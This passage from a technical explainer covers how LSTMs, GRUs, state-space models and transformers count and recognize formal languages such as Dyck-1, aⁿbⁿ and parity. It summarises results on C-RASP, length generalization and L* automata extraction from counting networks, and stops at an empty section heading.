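In exact arithmetic, a sigmoid never reaches 1, which limits the count. If f never exceeds 0.999, each step removes at least a thousandth of the stored value and adds at most 1, so the cell can never exceed 1,000. An LSTM with fixed weights therefore counts without limit only if f rounds to exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, that happens once the sigmoid's input exceeds about 17.

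A simple recurrent network with ReLU units can count too. Since a ReLU unit cannot go below 0, each counter needs two units, one that adds up the increments and one that adds up the decrements. After five a's and three b's, the two units hold 5 and 3, and the classifier that reads the network's final state checks whether the difference is 0. Weiss and colleagues note that such networks are notoriously hard to train. Each unit must multiply its old value by exactly 1 at each step. With a factor of 1.01, the first increment would grow about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps.

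### Why tanh networks and GRUs lose count

In a simple recurrent network, a tanh unit that counts by adding a small amount inside the tanh loses count as the total grows. Suppose that h starts at 0 and changes to tanh(h + 0.1) on each a and to tanh(h − 0.1) on each b. The first few a's raise h by almost 0.1 each, but the steps shrink and h levels off at about 0.61. From there, five b's bring it down to 0.05 and a sixth takes it below 0, whether there were 50 a's or 500.

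Weiss and colleagues point out that training can make the step small enough for the range of the training data, but longer strings still push the unit out of the region where it works.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a popular simplification of the LSTM, uses one gate z where the LSTM uses two:

h′ = z·h + (1 − z)·u,

where u comes from tanh. To keep the whole old value, z must be 1, and then nothing new enters. The result is always a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. An LSTM has the same limitation if its designer ties the two gates together by setting i to 1 − f.

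A GRU could still count by halving h at every symbol, but it would need to distinguish ever smaller differences in h, could not reverse the halving to count down, and would have to hold its gate at an exact intermediate value. Saturated gates are much easier to find and maintain in training.

Weiss and colleagues prove that a single-layer tanh network cannot keep a binary count of three or more digits, with one unit per digit, if one symbol must raise the count and another must lower it. Each unit is positive for 1 and negative for 0. A symbol's only effect is to add a fixed amount to each unit's input before tanh is applied. From 001, going up gives 010 and going down gives 000, so the "up" symbol must add more to the middle digit's unit than the "down" symbol does. From 011, going up gives 100 and going down gives 010, so the "up" symbol must add less, which contradicts the first requirement.

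### What trained networks did

In 2018, Weiss and colleagues tested whether networks learn these counters through training. They trained single-layer LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden dimensions to accept or reject strings, using n up to 100 for aⁿbⁿ and up to 50 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, until each network classified a held-out set perfectly.

The LSTM recognized aⁿbⁿ correctly up to n = 256, well beyond its training range. The GRU made errors within its training range. It accepted aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ for n above 38 and aⁿbⁿ⁺² for n above 97, and it stopped accepting aⁿbⁿ for n above 198. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the LSTM was correct up to n = 100, but the GRU wrongly accepted strings as short as a⁹b¹⁰c¹². Plots of the LSTM's cells showed one dimension clearly counting for aⁿbⁿ and two for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The GRU's values showed no such pattern.

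On 1,000 random test strings for each language, the LSTM scored 100% on aⁿbⁿ and 98.6% on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and the GRU scored 87.0% and 86.9%. The GRU's scores are worse than they look. Weiss and colleagues made the test strings by changing each letter's count by a random amount between −2 and 2. If all five amounts were equally likely, only about a fifth of the test strings for aⁿbⁿ and 4% of those for aⁿbⁿcⁿ were in the language, so a program that rejected every string would have scored about 80% and 96%.

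In aⁿbⁿ the counter changes direction only once, rising for each a and then falling for each b. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) tested networks on languages in which the counter can change direction any number of times. These were Dyck-1 and mixtures of several Dyck-1 languages, each with its own kind of bracket. The string ([)] belongs to such a mixture, because each kind of bracket balances separately, but it does not belong to Dyck-2. At each step the network had to predict which symbols could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was correct. The networks had three to eight hidden units and were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols. The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs, in percent, on strings of 52 symbols or more.

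| Language | Simple RNN (tanh) | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 7.19 | 84.38 | 100 |
| Two Dyck-1 languages mixed | 2.75 | 93.12 | 99.35 |
| Six Dyck-1 languages mixed | 0.15 | 85.14 | 98.14 |
| Dyck-2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A single hidden unit was enough for an LSTM to learn Dyck-1. On Dyck-2, where counting does not help, the LSTM failed even on its training strings, with a median of about 36%.

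### Drift

The LSTM of Weiss and colleagues failed above n = 256 because its gates were not fully saturated. They give the example of a cell that adds 0.99 for each a but subtracts only 0.98 for each b, so after aⁿbⁿ it holds 0.01n instead of 0.

Suppose the network accepts a string when the cell is within 0.49 of zero, which is half a downward step. It then classifies aⁿbⁿ correctly up to n = 48. After a⁵⁰b⁵⁰ the cell holds 0.5, so the network rejects the string. One more b brings the cell to −0.48, so it accepts a⁵⁰b⁵¹. From n = 148 it accepts aⁿbⁿ⁺² instead. The real LSTM also began to fail by accepting aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ instead of aⁿbⁿ. If its drift was steady and its threshold was also half a step, an error of 0.2% of a step per pair of letters would explain a failure at n = 256.

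A drifting counter is no more finite-state than an exact one. In the example, the number of b's that the network requires still grows with the number of a's, so the prefixes a, aa, aaa and so on belong to infinitely many behavioural states. The network has learned a non-regular language that differs slightly from aⁿbⁿ, and that language is the extraction target.

### Merrill's limit of ever larger weights

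The counter constructions need saturated gates. Merrill studies networks in the limit of infinite weights, where all gates saturate because every sigmoid gives 0 or 1. He defines acceptance using this limit. A network asymptotically accepts a language if, as its weights are multiplied by a factor N that goes to infinity, its probability of accepting tends to 1 for every string in the language and 0 for every other string.

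Scaling up the weights reduces drift very quickly. A sigmoid with an input of 10 falls short of 1 by about 0.00005, and doubling the input cuts the shortfall to about two billionths. For any given length, some finite N makes the network correct on all shorter strings. But longer strings may need a larger N, so the limit does not guarantee that any one trained network is correct at every length.

Merrill measures a network's memory by its state complexity, the number of different hidden states it can reach in the limit on strings of length n. In a GRU, the gate z becomes 0 or 1, so each unit either keeps its value or replaces it with −1 or 1. A unit that starts at 0 can therefore hold only −1, 0 or 1. This makes the GRU's state complexity constant, like that of simple tanh networks, and both accept exactly the regular languages.

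For an LSTM cell, the update becomes c′ = a·c + b, where a is 0 or 1 and b is −1, 0 or 1. Each step adds at most two values to the reachable set, one above the old maximum and one below the old minimum. After n symbols, a cell therefore has at most 2n + 1 possible values, and k cells have at most (2n + 1)ᵏ combinations. This is the same polynomial as for k counters, so the argument about palindromes also applies. After 100 symbols, ten cells have at most about 10²³ combinations, but there are about 10³⁰ binary strings of that length.

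Merrill's experiments show that trained networks can depart from the limit. He trained language models with only two hidden units on aⁿbⁿc with n from 5 to 1,000, and tested them with n from 2,000 to 2,200. To predict the c at the right position, a model must detect when the number of b's equals the number of a's. Simple tanh networks, GRUs and LSTMs all scored at least 99.9%, although the first two should be finite-state in the limit. Merrill suspects that they did better than the GRUs of Weiss and colleagues because predicting every next symbol gives a stronger training signal than predicting one label per string.

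He then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the hidden state at each step. The LSTM still scored 99.9%, but the simple network fell to 49.9% and the GRU to 53.9%. Both still predicted every c correctly, which suggests that they predicted c after almost every b. So the limit describes these networks well once noise erases the small differences between their hidden states. Without noise, a tanh network can behave like a counter on strings of thousands of symbols, and an extraction procedure that only runs the network on such strings cannot distinguish it from one.

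### State-space models and linear recurrent networks

An LSTM has to read its input in order, because its gates depend on its previous output. Many newer language models use recurrent layers with a linear update instead,

h′ = A(x)·h + B(x),

where the matrix A and the vector B depend only on the current input x. Any run of linear updates combines into a single linear update, so the hardware can process different stretches of text in parallel and then join the results. In state-space models such as Mamba, A is diagonal, which means that each hidden number has its own multiplier and does not mix with the others.

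Such a layer can count, because with a multiplier of 1 and a B of 1 or −1 it performs the same update as a saturated LSTM cell. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, proved that these models can handle aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1 at any length. Like Weiss and colleagues, they assume "finite precision", meaning a fixed number of bits after the point but no limit on the bits before it. If the total number of bits were fixed, every counter would have a maximum value. In Sarrof and colleagues' experiments, trained Mamba models generalized to longer strings less well on counting tasks than on finite-state tasks.

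Mamba can't do some very simple finite-state tasks. In its update, h′ = ah + b, the multiplier a is never negative. On a string of 1s, h therefore moves in only one direction, converging or growing but never alternating. Sarrof and colleagues proved that no model with this restriction can recognize the strings with an even number of 1s, a task known as parity, which a two-state DFA can do. A multiplier of −1 for each 1 would solve parity by flipping the sign of h. Mamba can, however, check whether a string has as many a's as b's, which no DFA can do.

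More generally, Sarrof and colleagues proved that, of the regular languages, models with non-negative multipliers recognize exactly the star-free ones, which do not require counting modulo some number. For example, remembering the most recent value of a variable is a star-free task.

Rounding can change these results. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* compares number formats for models with a diagonal A, all with a fixed number of bits:

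- With floating-point numbers and non-negative multipliers, parity remains impossible. Multiplying, adding and rounding never reverse the order of two numbers, so repeating the same update can't produce a cycle.
- With floating-point numbers and negative multipliers, parity becomes possible. An update can now reverse the order, which allows cycles of length two but no longer ones within a layer.
- With unsigned integers that wrap around, parity is possible even without negative multipliers. An 8-bit counter returns to 0 after 255, so adding 1 at each step already counts modulo 256.

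In none of these formats can a diagonal model count modulo 3, however many layers it has.

Counting modulo 3 requires a cycle of three states, such as repeated rotation by 120 degrees. A diagonal matrix of real numbers cannot produce this cycle because it can only scale or flip each coordinate. DeltaNet, another linear recurrent layer, instead uses a matrix that mixes coordinates. For each token, it computes a direction k, a value v and a strength β. It then multiplies the part of its state along k by 1 − β and adds βv. If β is at most 1, the result is a weighted average of the old value and v, as in the GRU, so the layer replaces values along a single direction and cannot accumulate them.

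If β may go up to 2, the multiplier can reach −1 and the update becomes a reflection. Reflecting once for each 1 in the input computes parity. Two reflections in lines 60 degrees apart make a rotation by 120 degrees. Reflecting a number first in 0 and then in 1/2 adds 1 to it, so reflections can also be used to count. DeltaProduct, a later design, applies several such updates per token. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) reports that Grazzi and colleagues proved that products of such matrices are enough to recognize any regular language.

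*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* compares linear recurrent networks with older, nonlinear ones. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, nonlinear networks can solve problems that no linear one can, but hardware cannot process them in parallel as efficiently. In experiments, only nonlinear networks did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. Both nonlinear networks and DeltaNet-style layers learned to multiply long sequences of matrices, but Mamba did not.

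Experiments on finite-state tasks only partly follow the theory. *M²RNN* (2026) trained networks to track the order of three objects through up to 128 rearrangements and tested them on up to 512. DeltaNet with gates and a negative multiplier did not learn the task. The DeltaProduct version was nearly perfect up to 256 rearrangements but failed beyond that. A GRU scored at least 99.5% at every length tested; it cannot hold an unbounded counter, but tracking a finite state does not require one.

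*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports better results for gated DeltaNet on different tasks. Its 275-million-parameter models were trained on sequences of up to 256 variable assignments and tested on sequences of up to 64,000. They remained accurate at every length when the assignments set variables to new values or increased them modulo some number. When variables could also swap values, models with negative multipliers stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length, while models without them failed as soon as sequences exceeded the training length.

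Earlier theory made it surprising that models without negative multipliers succeeded on the modular task. The paper explains their success by constructing a DeltaNet without negative multipliers that recognizes even-length strings of a's. The construction depends on rounding, so it does not contradict the result of Grazzi and colleagues, who assumed exact arithmetic. It also does not contradict the impossibility result for diagonal models, because that proof treats each coordinate separately, while DeltaNet mixes them.

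Uncertainty about the state causes a different problem. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) found that DeltaNet with negative multipliers can learn to track variables from records of Python sessions that reveal the state only occasionally. But if the updates are random, the network has to maintain probabilities and rescale them after each observation, and a linear update cannot do the rescaling. Without it, the stored numbers can shrink exponentially until they are too small for the available precision.

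Even when a linear model can represent a finite-state machine, training may not produce that representation. In *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026) show how to write any finite-state machine with outputs as a linear state-space model. Their construction requires an input that already encodes the machine's current state together with the next symbol, so the linear update only records a transition determined outside it. They also trained randomly initialized state-space models to imitate finite-state controllers from a standard benchmark, but these models needed orders of magnitude more data than the automata-learning algorithm L* and did not learn the controllers' state structure.

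Fishell and colleagues then combined the two methods on controllers that share a resource among several users and must also track how far each user's total is from the average. No finite automaton can do this exactly, because the totals have no upper limit. They used automata learning to extract the finite-state part, initialized a state-space model with it, and trained the model on the full task. The model converged two to five times faster than a randomly initialized one.

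## How attention counts without a running state

An LSTM counts by updating a stored number at every symbol. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, have no such number. At each position they combine information from all earlier symbols, and they can count by averaging it. This lets them recognize balanced brackets, which no DFA can do. Yet transformers trained on parity, which a DFA tracks with two states, fail on strings longer than those in training.

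### Causal attention and its growing memory

A transformer turns each symbol into a vector and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention combines information from different positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the variants of this design. In the usual one, the layer computes a key and a value vⱼ for each position j, and a query for each position i. The dot product of i's query and j's key, up to a constant factor, is the score sᵢⱼ. The output at position i is a weighted average of the values,

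aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ)).

This attention is causal, meaning position i uses only positions 1 to i. Language models need this because they predict each symbol from the ones before it.

A transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier symbols because it needs them to process the next one. A small transformer with four layers and 256 dimensions adds 2,048 numbers to its memory for every symbol it reads, while an LSTM with ten cells keeps only 20 numbers, however long the input is. A transformer therefore has no state vector of fixed size. The method that Weiss and colleagues use for equivalence queries divides up a space of fixed-size state vectors, so it cannot be applied directly to a transformer.

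Behavioural states are still well defined, because they depend only on which strings the network accepts. A transformer, like the h/2 unit with threshold 1/2, can store its whole input and still have only two behavioural states.

### Counting by averaging

If all keys are zero, every score is 0 and each of the i positions gets the weight 1/i. This is uniform attention, and it computes an ordinary average. Let the value be +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. The output at position i is then

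(opening brackets − closing brackets) / i.

The numerator is the balance, which an LSTM would keep in its counter. Dividing the balance by the length doesn't change its sign, so the result is 0 exactly when the balance is 0.

A string belongs to Dyck-1 if its balance is 0 at the end and never negative before that. Since the first layer computes the average at every position, the feed-forward network can set a flag to 1 wherever the average is negative and to 0 elsewhere. A second layer of uniform attention then averages the flags. The transformer accepts if both averages are 0 at the last position.

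The string)( has two brackets of each kind, but its third symbol closes a bracket that nothing opened:

| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Average in the first layer | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Flag | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average flag in the second layer | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The final balance is 0, but the average flag is 1/4, so the transformer rejects. On (())(), the first-layer averages are 1, 1, 1/3, 0, 1/5 and 0. None is negative, so every flag is 0 and the transformer accepts.

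After n symbols, a string with one unclosed bracket gives an average of 1/n, and a balanced string gives 0. The smallest difference that matters therefore shrinks as n grows, whereas in an LSTM's counter it stays at 1. Attention has to make ever finer distinctions, like the h/2 unit, because an average can't leave the range of the values it combines. But like a counter, and unlike a stack, the average needs only about log₂ n bits, so log precision is enough.

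The flag is harder for a real network because ReLU units can't jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) allow such jumps in their theory and note that ReLU networks can approximate them. A single ReLU unit could instead output the size of the negative average, but if the balance is negative only at the second-to-last position, the second layer's output is 1/(n(n − 1)), about a millionth for n = 1,000.

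An average also preserves proportions but not totals. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) gives the example of the strings 10 and 1100, which a transformer can't tell apart if its attention is not causal and it has no positional encodings (vectors that mark each symbol's position). Proportions are enough for comparing two counts. To compare a count with a fixed number such as 3, a transformer can use a marker that occurs exactly once, for instance at the start of the string. The average for the marker is 1/n, so there are at least three a's exactly when the average for a is at least three times the average for the marker.

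Large vocabularies cause another problem. If the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are symbols, each symbol can have its own coordinate, and the average holds all the frequencies separately. With fewer dimensions, symbols have to share coordinates. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found that exact counting then becomes numerically unstable and practically unlearnable. The accuracy of the transformers they trained dropped sharply at this threshold. Bracket languages with a few symbols are far below it.

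### C-RASP

C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, is a small programming language for this kind of computation. A program computes a series of values at every position i of the string. Some are true or false, and others are whole numbers. The program may

- test which symbol is at position i,
- combine conditions with "and" and "not",
- count the positions up to i at which an earlier condition holds,
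- add and subtract counts and constants, and
- compare two numbers.

It has no loops and no variables that change from one symbol to the next. It accepts a string if its last condition is true at the last position. For Dyck-1, five lines are enough:

1. opened(i) = the number of positions up to i with an opening bracket
2. closed(i) = the number of positions up to i with a closing bracket
3. negative(i) is true if opened(i) < closed(i)
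4. failures(i) = the number of positions up to i where negative is true
5. accept(i) is true if opened(i) = closed(i) and failures(i) = 0

The depth of a program is how deeply its counts are nested. This one has depth two, because line 4 counts positions at which a comparison of counts holds. No program of depth one would work, because its output depends only on the total number of each symbol and on the last symbol, which are the same for the unbalanced string `)(()` and the balanced string `(())`.

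Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved that programs of depth k recognize exactly the same languages as transformers with k layers. Their transformers have causal attention, a start symbol and no positional encodings. They round every number to a fixed number of bits, except the sums inside attention, where they round only the final quotient. Rounding a quotient can preserve its comparison with 0. For example, rounding down to p bits after the point leaves 0 unchanged but turns −1/n into −1/2ᵖ or less, however large n is. If the transformer also rounds the sums, it can recognize only some of the regular languages.

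They also proved that extra depth always adds something. Their test language Lₖ contains the strings made of k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a, so aabaa belongs to L₃. According to the theory, a transformer without positional encodings needs k − 2 layers for Lₖ. The accuracy of trained models, in percent, mostly jumps where the theory predicts:

| Language | Accuracy with one layer too few | Accuracy with k − 2 layers |
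|---|---|---|
| L₄ | 22 | 100 |
| L₆ | 37 | 100 |
| L₈ | 75 | 95 |
| L₁₀ | 77 | 96 |
| L₁₂ | 27 | 62 |

All these languages are regular, and a DFA with k + 2 states recognizes Lₖ. Each additional block requires only one more state in a DFA but another layer in a transformer.

Like counter machines, C-RASP programs cannot recognize Dyck-2. Huang and colleagues cut a string of 2N symbols in half and showed that a C-RASP program's computation on the second half needs at most C · log N bits of information about the first, where C depends on the program but not on N. Those bits can take about Nᶜ different values, too few to distinguish the 2ᴺ possible sequences of N opening brackets.

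### Multiplying counts

C-RASP can add counts but not multiply them. Attention can do both, as Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, showed. In their model, attention is not causal, so every position uses the whole string. Suppose that a first layer has given every position the share of b's, |b|/n. The feed-forward network keeps this number at positions with an a and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. Averaging again gives

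(|a| · |b|) / n².

Each further layer can multiply by another count, so transformers can test any inequality between polynomials in the symbol counts. For example, they can test whether the share of a's in a string of length n is below 1/√2, or equivalently whether 2|a|² < n². C-RASP can express only linear conditions on the counts.

This power makes these transformers harder to verify. Sälzer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether a given transformer of this kind accepts any string at all, even with two attention layers. Their proof encodes the problem of whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, which is undecidable. For a DFA, the same question can be answered by checking whether any accepting state is reachable.

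Sälzer and colleagues also trained transformers on the strings with |b| ≤ |a|ᵏ, for k from 1 to 5. After training on 500,000 strings of up to 500 symbols, the models scored at least 99% on new strings of those lengths and 94% to 97% on strings of 501 to 1,000 symbols. The researchers conclude that transformers can learn counting properties beyond C-RASP.

The longer strings are a weak test of that conclusion. For k = 5, the rule "at least four a's" is correct on every string of 501 to 1,000 symbols, and a DFA with five states can apply it. For k = 2, the required number of a's rises from 22 to 32 over these lengths, and a straight line fits that rise closely. These scores therefore don't show that the trained models compute polynomials, although the construction proves that transformers can.

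### Parity and flip-flop

C-RASP can express some non-regular languages, but it can't express parity. Huang and colleagues prove this using strings that contain only a's. After i symbols, a simple count is either i or 0, so a comparison of such counts compares two linear functions of i. Beyond some length, that comparison is always true or always false. A count of the positions where it holds then either grows by one with each symbol or stays constant, so comparisons at the next depth also become always true or always false. Every program therefore accepts all sufficiently long strings of a's or rejects them all, but parity changes with each added a.

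To account for positional encodings, Huang and colleagues extended C-RASP with positional information that repeats periodically or concerns only nearby positions. The extended language can recognize strings of a's of even length, because it can mark every second position. It still can't express parity for strings of a's and b's, because b's can serve as padding. If each a sits in the middle of a long enough block of b's, and the block length is a multiple of every period in the program, all a's have the same positional information.

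Another regular language outside C-RASP is flip-flop, the strings over {a, b, e} whose last symbol other than e is b. A two-state DFA can recognize it by tracking whether a or b appeared last. Averages over the whole string don't determine this.

The same problem arises when transformers check plans. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) consider actions that put balls in a bag or take them out. If every action has to change what is in the bag, the transformer can tell whether the red ball is there by comparing how often the plan adds and removes it. If the plan may also add a ball that is already there, only the last action on the red ball matters, and the task becomes flip-flop.

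| Language | Smallest DFA | LSTM with saturated gates | C-RASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | none | yes | yes |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | none | yes | yes |
| Five alternating blocks (L₅) | 7 states | yes | yes |
| Parity | 2 states | yes | no |
| Flip-flop | 2 states | yes | no |
| Dyck-2 | none | no | no |

So C-RASP can express some non-regular languages but not every regular one, and the number of states in a DFA is a poor guide to how hard its language is for a transformer.

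In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer with positional encodings that recognizes parity, so the architecture doesn't rule it out, but training on short strings doesn't produce such a transformer. The limits also apply only to transformers that answer without writing intermediate symbols. A transformer that can write them can record the parity so far after each input symbol, which gives it a running state.

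*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) shows that C-RASP can express exactly the regular languages that can be built, in a precise algebraic sense, from bracket languages of limited depth. An algorithm can check whether a regular language is one of these in time polynomial in the size of its syntactic monoid, an algebraic counterpart of its smallest DFA.

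C-RASP can express (ab+bbaa)\*, the strings made of the pieces ab and bbaa, but not the similar-looking (ab+aabb)\*. If each a adds 1 to a balance and each b subtracts 1, the balance is −2 once and −1 twice during each bbaa, so a program can enforce the correct order by comparing how often these values have occurred. Comparing counts doesn't work for the other language, which contains aabbaabb but not aababbab, although in both strings the balance is 0 twice, 1 four times and 2 twice.

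### Training on short strings, testing on long ones

Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why C-RASP might predict what transformers learn. They consider an idealized training procedure that picks, for each n, a transformer that is correct on all strings of up to n/2 symbols and whose complexity is close to the minimum. Complexity includes the number of layers, the precision, the size of the weights and any attention between distant positions that depends on position alone. If an extended C-RASP program exists for the task, then from some n onwards every transformer picked is correct on strings of up to n symbols. This is because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length, so training on long enough strings rules out all the wrong ones.

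They then trained real transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150, counting a string as correct only if every prediction in it was correct. The tasks included 17 regular languages. For 13 of them, they found a program in extended C-RASP, and the transformers generalized to the longer strings. For the other four, which include flip-flop, they proved that no such program exists, and the transformers failed. On a separate set of algorithmic tasks, transformers generalized on majority (the strings with more of one symbol than the other), but not on parity, addition, or copying strings with repeated symbols.

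Yang, Veseli and colleagues repeated the test with 125 regular languages. They trained models on 10,000 strings per language, again of up to 50 symbols, to predict the state of the DFA after every prefix. In tests on strings of up to 500 symbols, models for languages in C-RASP stayed almost perfect well beyond the training lengths. For other languages, accuracy collapsed soon after 50 symbols.

These models were not typical results of training, however. The researchers chose the model size that did best on the longest test strings, tried up to 1,000 random initializations until five models were perfect on the training lengths, and plotted the best of the five. The experiment shows that training can find a solution that works at ten times the training length, but it provides less evidence about how often an ordinary training run will find one.

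### How long is long enough?

The theorem of Huang and colleagues doesn't specify how long the training strings must be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee, in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first numerical bounds, for modified transformers with one or two layers. But Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs of depth two. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether two programs accept the same strings, by checking all strings up to that length, but that problem is undecidable because programs of depth two can encode polynomial equations. For the weaker class of transformers that also round inside attention, a sufficient length can be computed, but it can be exponential in the size of the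 program.

Length also matters for languages that are in C-RASP but only have long programs. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, compared three tasks for values of k from 2 to 64:

- COUNTₖ: the string has more than k a's.
- MAJₖ: it has more than k a's and more a's than b's.
- PARITYₖ: the number of a's is even and at most 2k.

C-RASP can express all three. The programs for COUNTₖ and MAJₖ are short because they only need to contain the number k. A program for PARITYₖ has to list the even numbers up to 2k, and Zetzsche and colleagues proved that, in the two fragments of C-RASP they study, its length must grow at least in proportion to k. DFA size doesn't reflect this difference, since COUNTₖ needs k + 2 states and PARITYₖ needs 2k + 2, both of which grow linearly with k.

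The same four-layer transformer was trained on each task, with strings of up to 50 symbols for the smaller values of k and up to 256 for k = 64. On strings two to three times as long as the longest in training, accuracy was at least 93.8% for COUNTₖ and 96.8% for MAJₖ. For PARITYₖ, it was almost perfect at k = 2 but fell to 84.2% at k = 8 and 74.2% at k = 64. At k = 64, the transformer did no better than a model that ignored parity and checked only the upper limit, which would score at least 75% because only a quarter of the test strings have an odd number of a's.

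### A counter or a length-limited imitation

A model that passes such tests may have learned to compare counts at any length, or only up to some length. Zetzsche and colleagues show that for any C-RASP program and any length n, a formula in a weaker, finite-state fragment of C-RASP gives the same answers on all strings of up to n symbols. The formula's size grows only polynomially with n and the size of the program. Tests on strings of limited length therefore can't prove that a model has an unlimited counter.

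Tests on longer strings can make it unlikely that a model has learned an imitation that works only at the training lengths. MAJₖ is the most informative of the three tasks because it is not regular. Zetzsche and colleagues drew the number of a's uniformly from the possible values, so at a length of about 125, each value accounts for roughly 0.8% of the test strings. A model that placed the boundary between acceptance and rejection about four a's from the correct place would score 96.8%, the lowest accuracy for MAJₖ. At k = 64, the model scored 99.8% on strings of 513 to 768 symbols, which corresponds to an error of about one a. So this transformer compares counts almost exactly at up to three times its training length. These results don't show whether it still does so at 10,000 symbols, where a single a changes the average by a ten-thousandth.

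Random test strings rarely come this close to the boundary, so average accuracy is a poor measure of where a model stops counting. A better test compares n opening brackets followed by n closing brackets with the same string plus one more closing bracket, for increasing n. The first n at which the model fails to distinguish the two is where its counting first fails on strings of this form.

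## Why L* keeps adding states on a network that counts

L* is guaranteed to stop if the language is regular. If a network counts or tracks nesting without limit, its language is not regular, and L* with a correct teacher never stops. Every hypothesis is a DFA with finitely many states, but the network's language has infinitely many behavioural states, so the two disagree on at least one string. A correct teacher returns such a string as a counterexample, and the same happens with every later hypothesis.

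L* also takes only finitely many steps from one hypothesis to the next. With k suffixes in the table there are at most 2ᵏ different rows, so closing the table moves only finitely many prefixes to the upper part. Each repair of an inconsistency separates two upper prefixes that had the same row. There are only finitely many such pairs, and closing the table creates no new ones, because L* moves a prefix up only if its row is new.

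The number of states rises with every counterexample. Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, shows why. Take a counterexample w with n symbols. For each i from 0 to n, replace the first i symbols of w with the prefix that represents the hypothesis's state after reading them, and run the network on the result. At i = 0 the string is w itself, so the result is the network's output for w. At i = n only the prefix for the final state is left, so the result is the hypothesis's output for w. These outputs differ, so the output must change at some i in between. There, the remaining symbols of w separate two prefixes that the hypothesis treated as one state, and L* has to give them different states. After k counterexamples, the hypothesis therefore has more than k states.

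Angluin's version of L* keeps every counterexample in its table, and there are only finitely many strings of each length. So if the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample, the hypotheses eventually become correct on all strings up to any given length, but none is correct on strings of every length.

### Balanced brackets, one level at a time

On Dyck-1, the first table has only the suffix ε. The row of ε is "yes", and the prefixes `(` and `)` both have the row "no", so L* treats `(` and `)` as one state. This is a mistake, because only `(` can be extended to a balanced string. The resulting two-state DFA goes back to its accepting start state on `()`, and therefore also on `))`. The teacher returns `))`, the shortest string that the DFA misclassifies.

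L* adds `)` and `))` to the upper part of the table. The prefixes `(` and `)` still have the same row, but another closing bracket leads to "yes" from one and "no" from the other, so L* adds the suffix `)`. The important rows are now:

| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix `)` | State in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | no | depth 0 |
| `(` | no | yes | depth 1 |
| `)` | no | no | dead |
| `((` | no | no | dead |

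A dead state is one from which no continuation leads to acceptance. The prefix `((` is not really dead, because two closing brackets would complete it, but no suffix in the table has two closing brackets. The hypothesis therefore has three states and accepts exactly the balanced strings of depth one or less. Its shortest counterexample is `(())`.

After L* adds this string and its prefixes, the table is inconsistent again. The prefixes `((` and `)` have the same row, but `(()` and `))` do not. L* adds the suffix `))`, which gives the prefix `((` a row of its own:

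| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix `)` | Suffix `))` | State in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | no | no | depth 0 |
| `(` | no | yes | no | depth 1 |
| `((` | no | no | yes | depth 2 |
| `)` | no | no | no | dead |
| `(((` | no | no | no | dead |

Now `(((` looks dead, and the next counterexample is `((()))`. In general, when the suffixes run up to m closing brackets, the row for a prefix with d ≤ m open brackets has a single "yes", under the suffix of d closing brackets. The rows for deeper prefixes are all "no", so these prefixes look the same as broken ones. The hypothesis is the smallest DFA for Dyck-1 cut off at depth m, with m + 2 states. The shortest string it misclassifies is m + 1 opening brackets followed by m + 1 closing ones, and this counterexample raises m by one.

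Depth rises by one at a time only because the teacher returns the shortest counterexample. If the teacher answered the three-state hypothesis with five opening brackets followed by five closing brackets, L* would go straight from m = 1 to m = 5. Larger steps don't change the outcome, since each still ends at some finite m.

### The same run on trained networks

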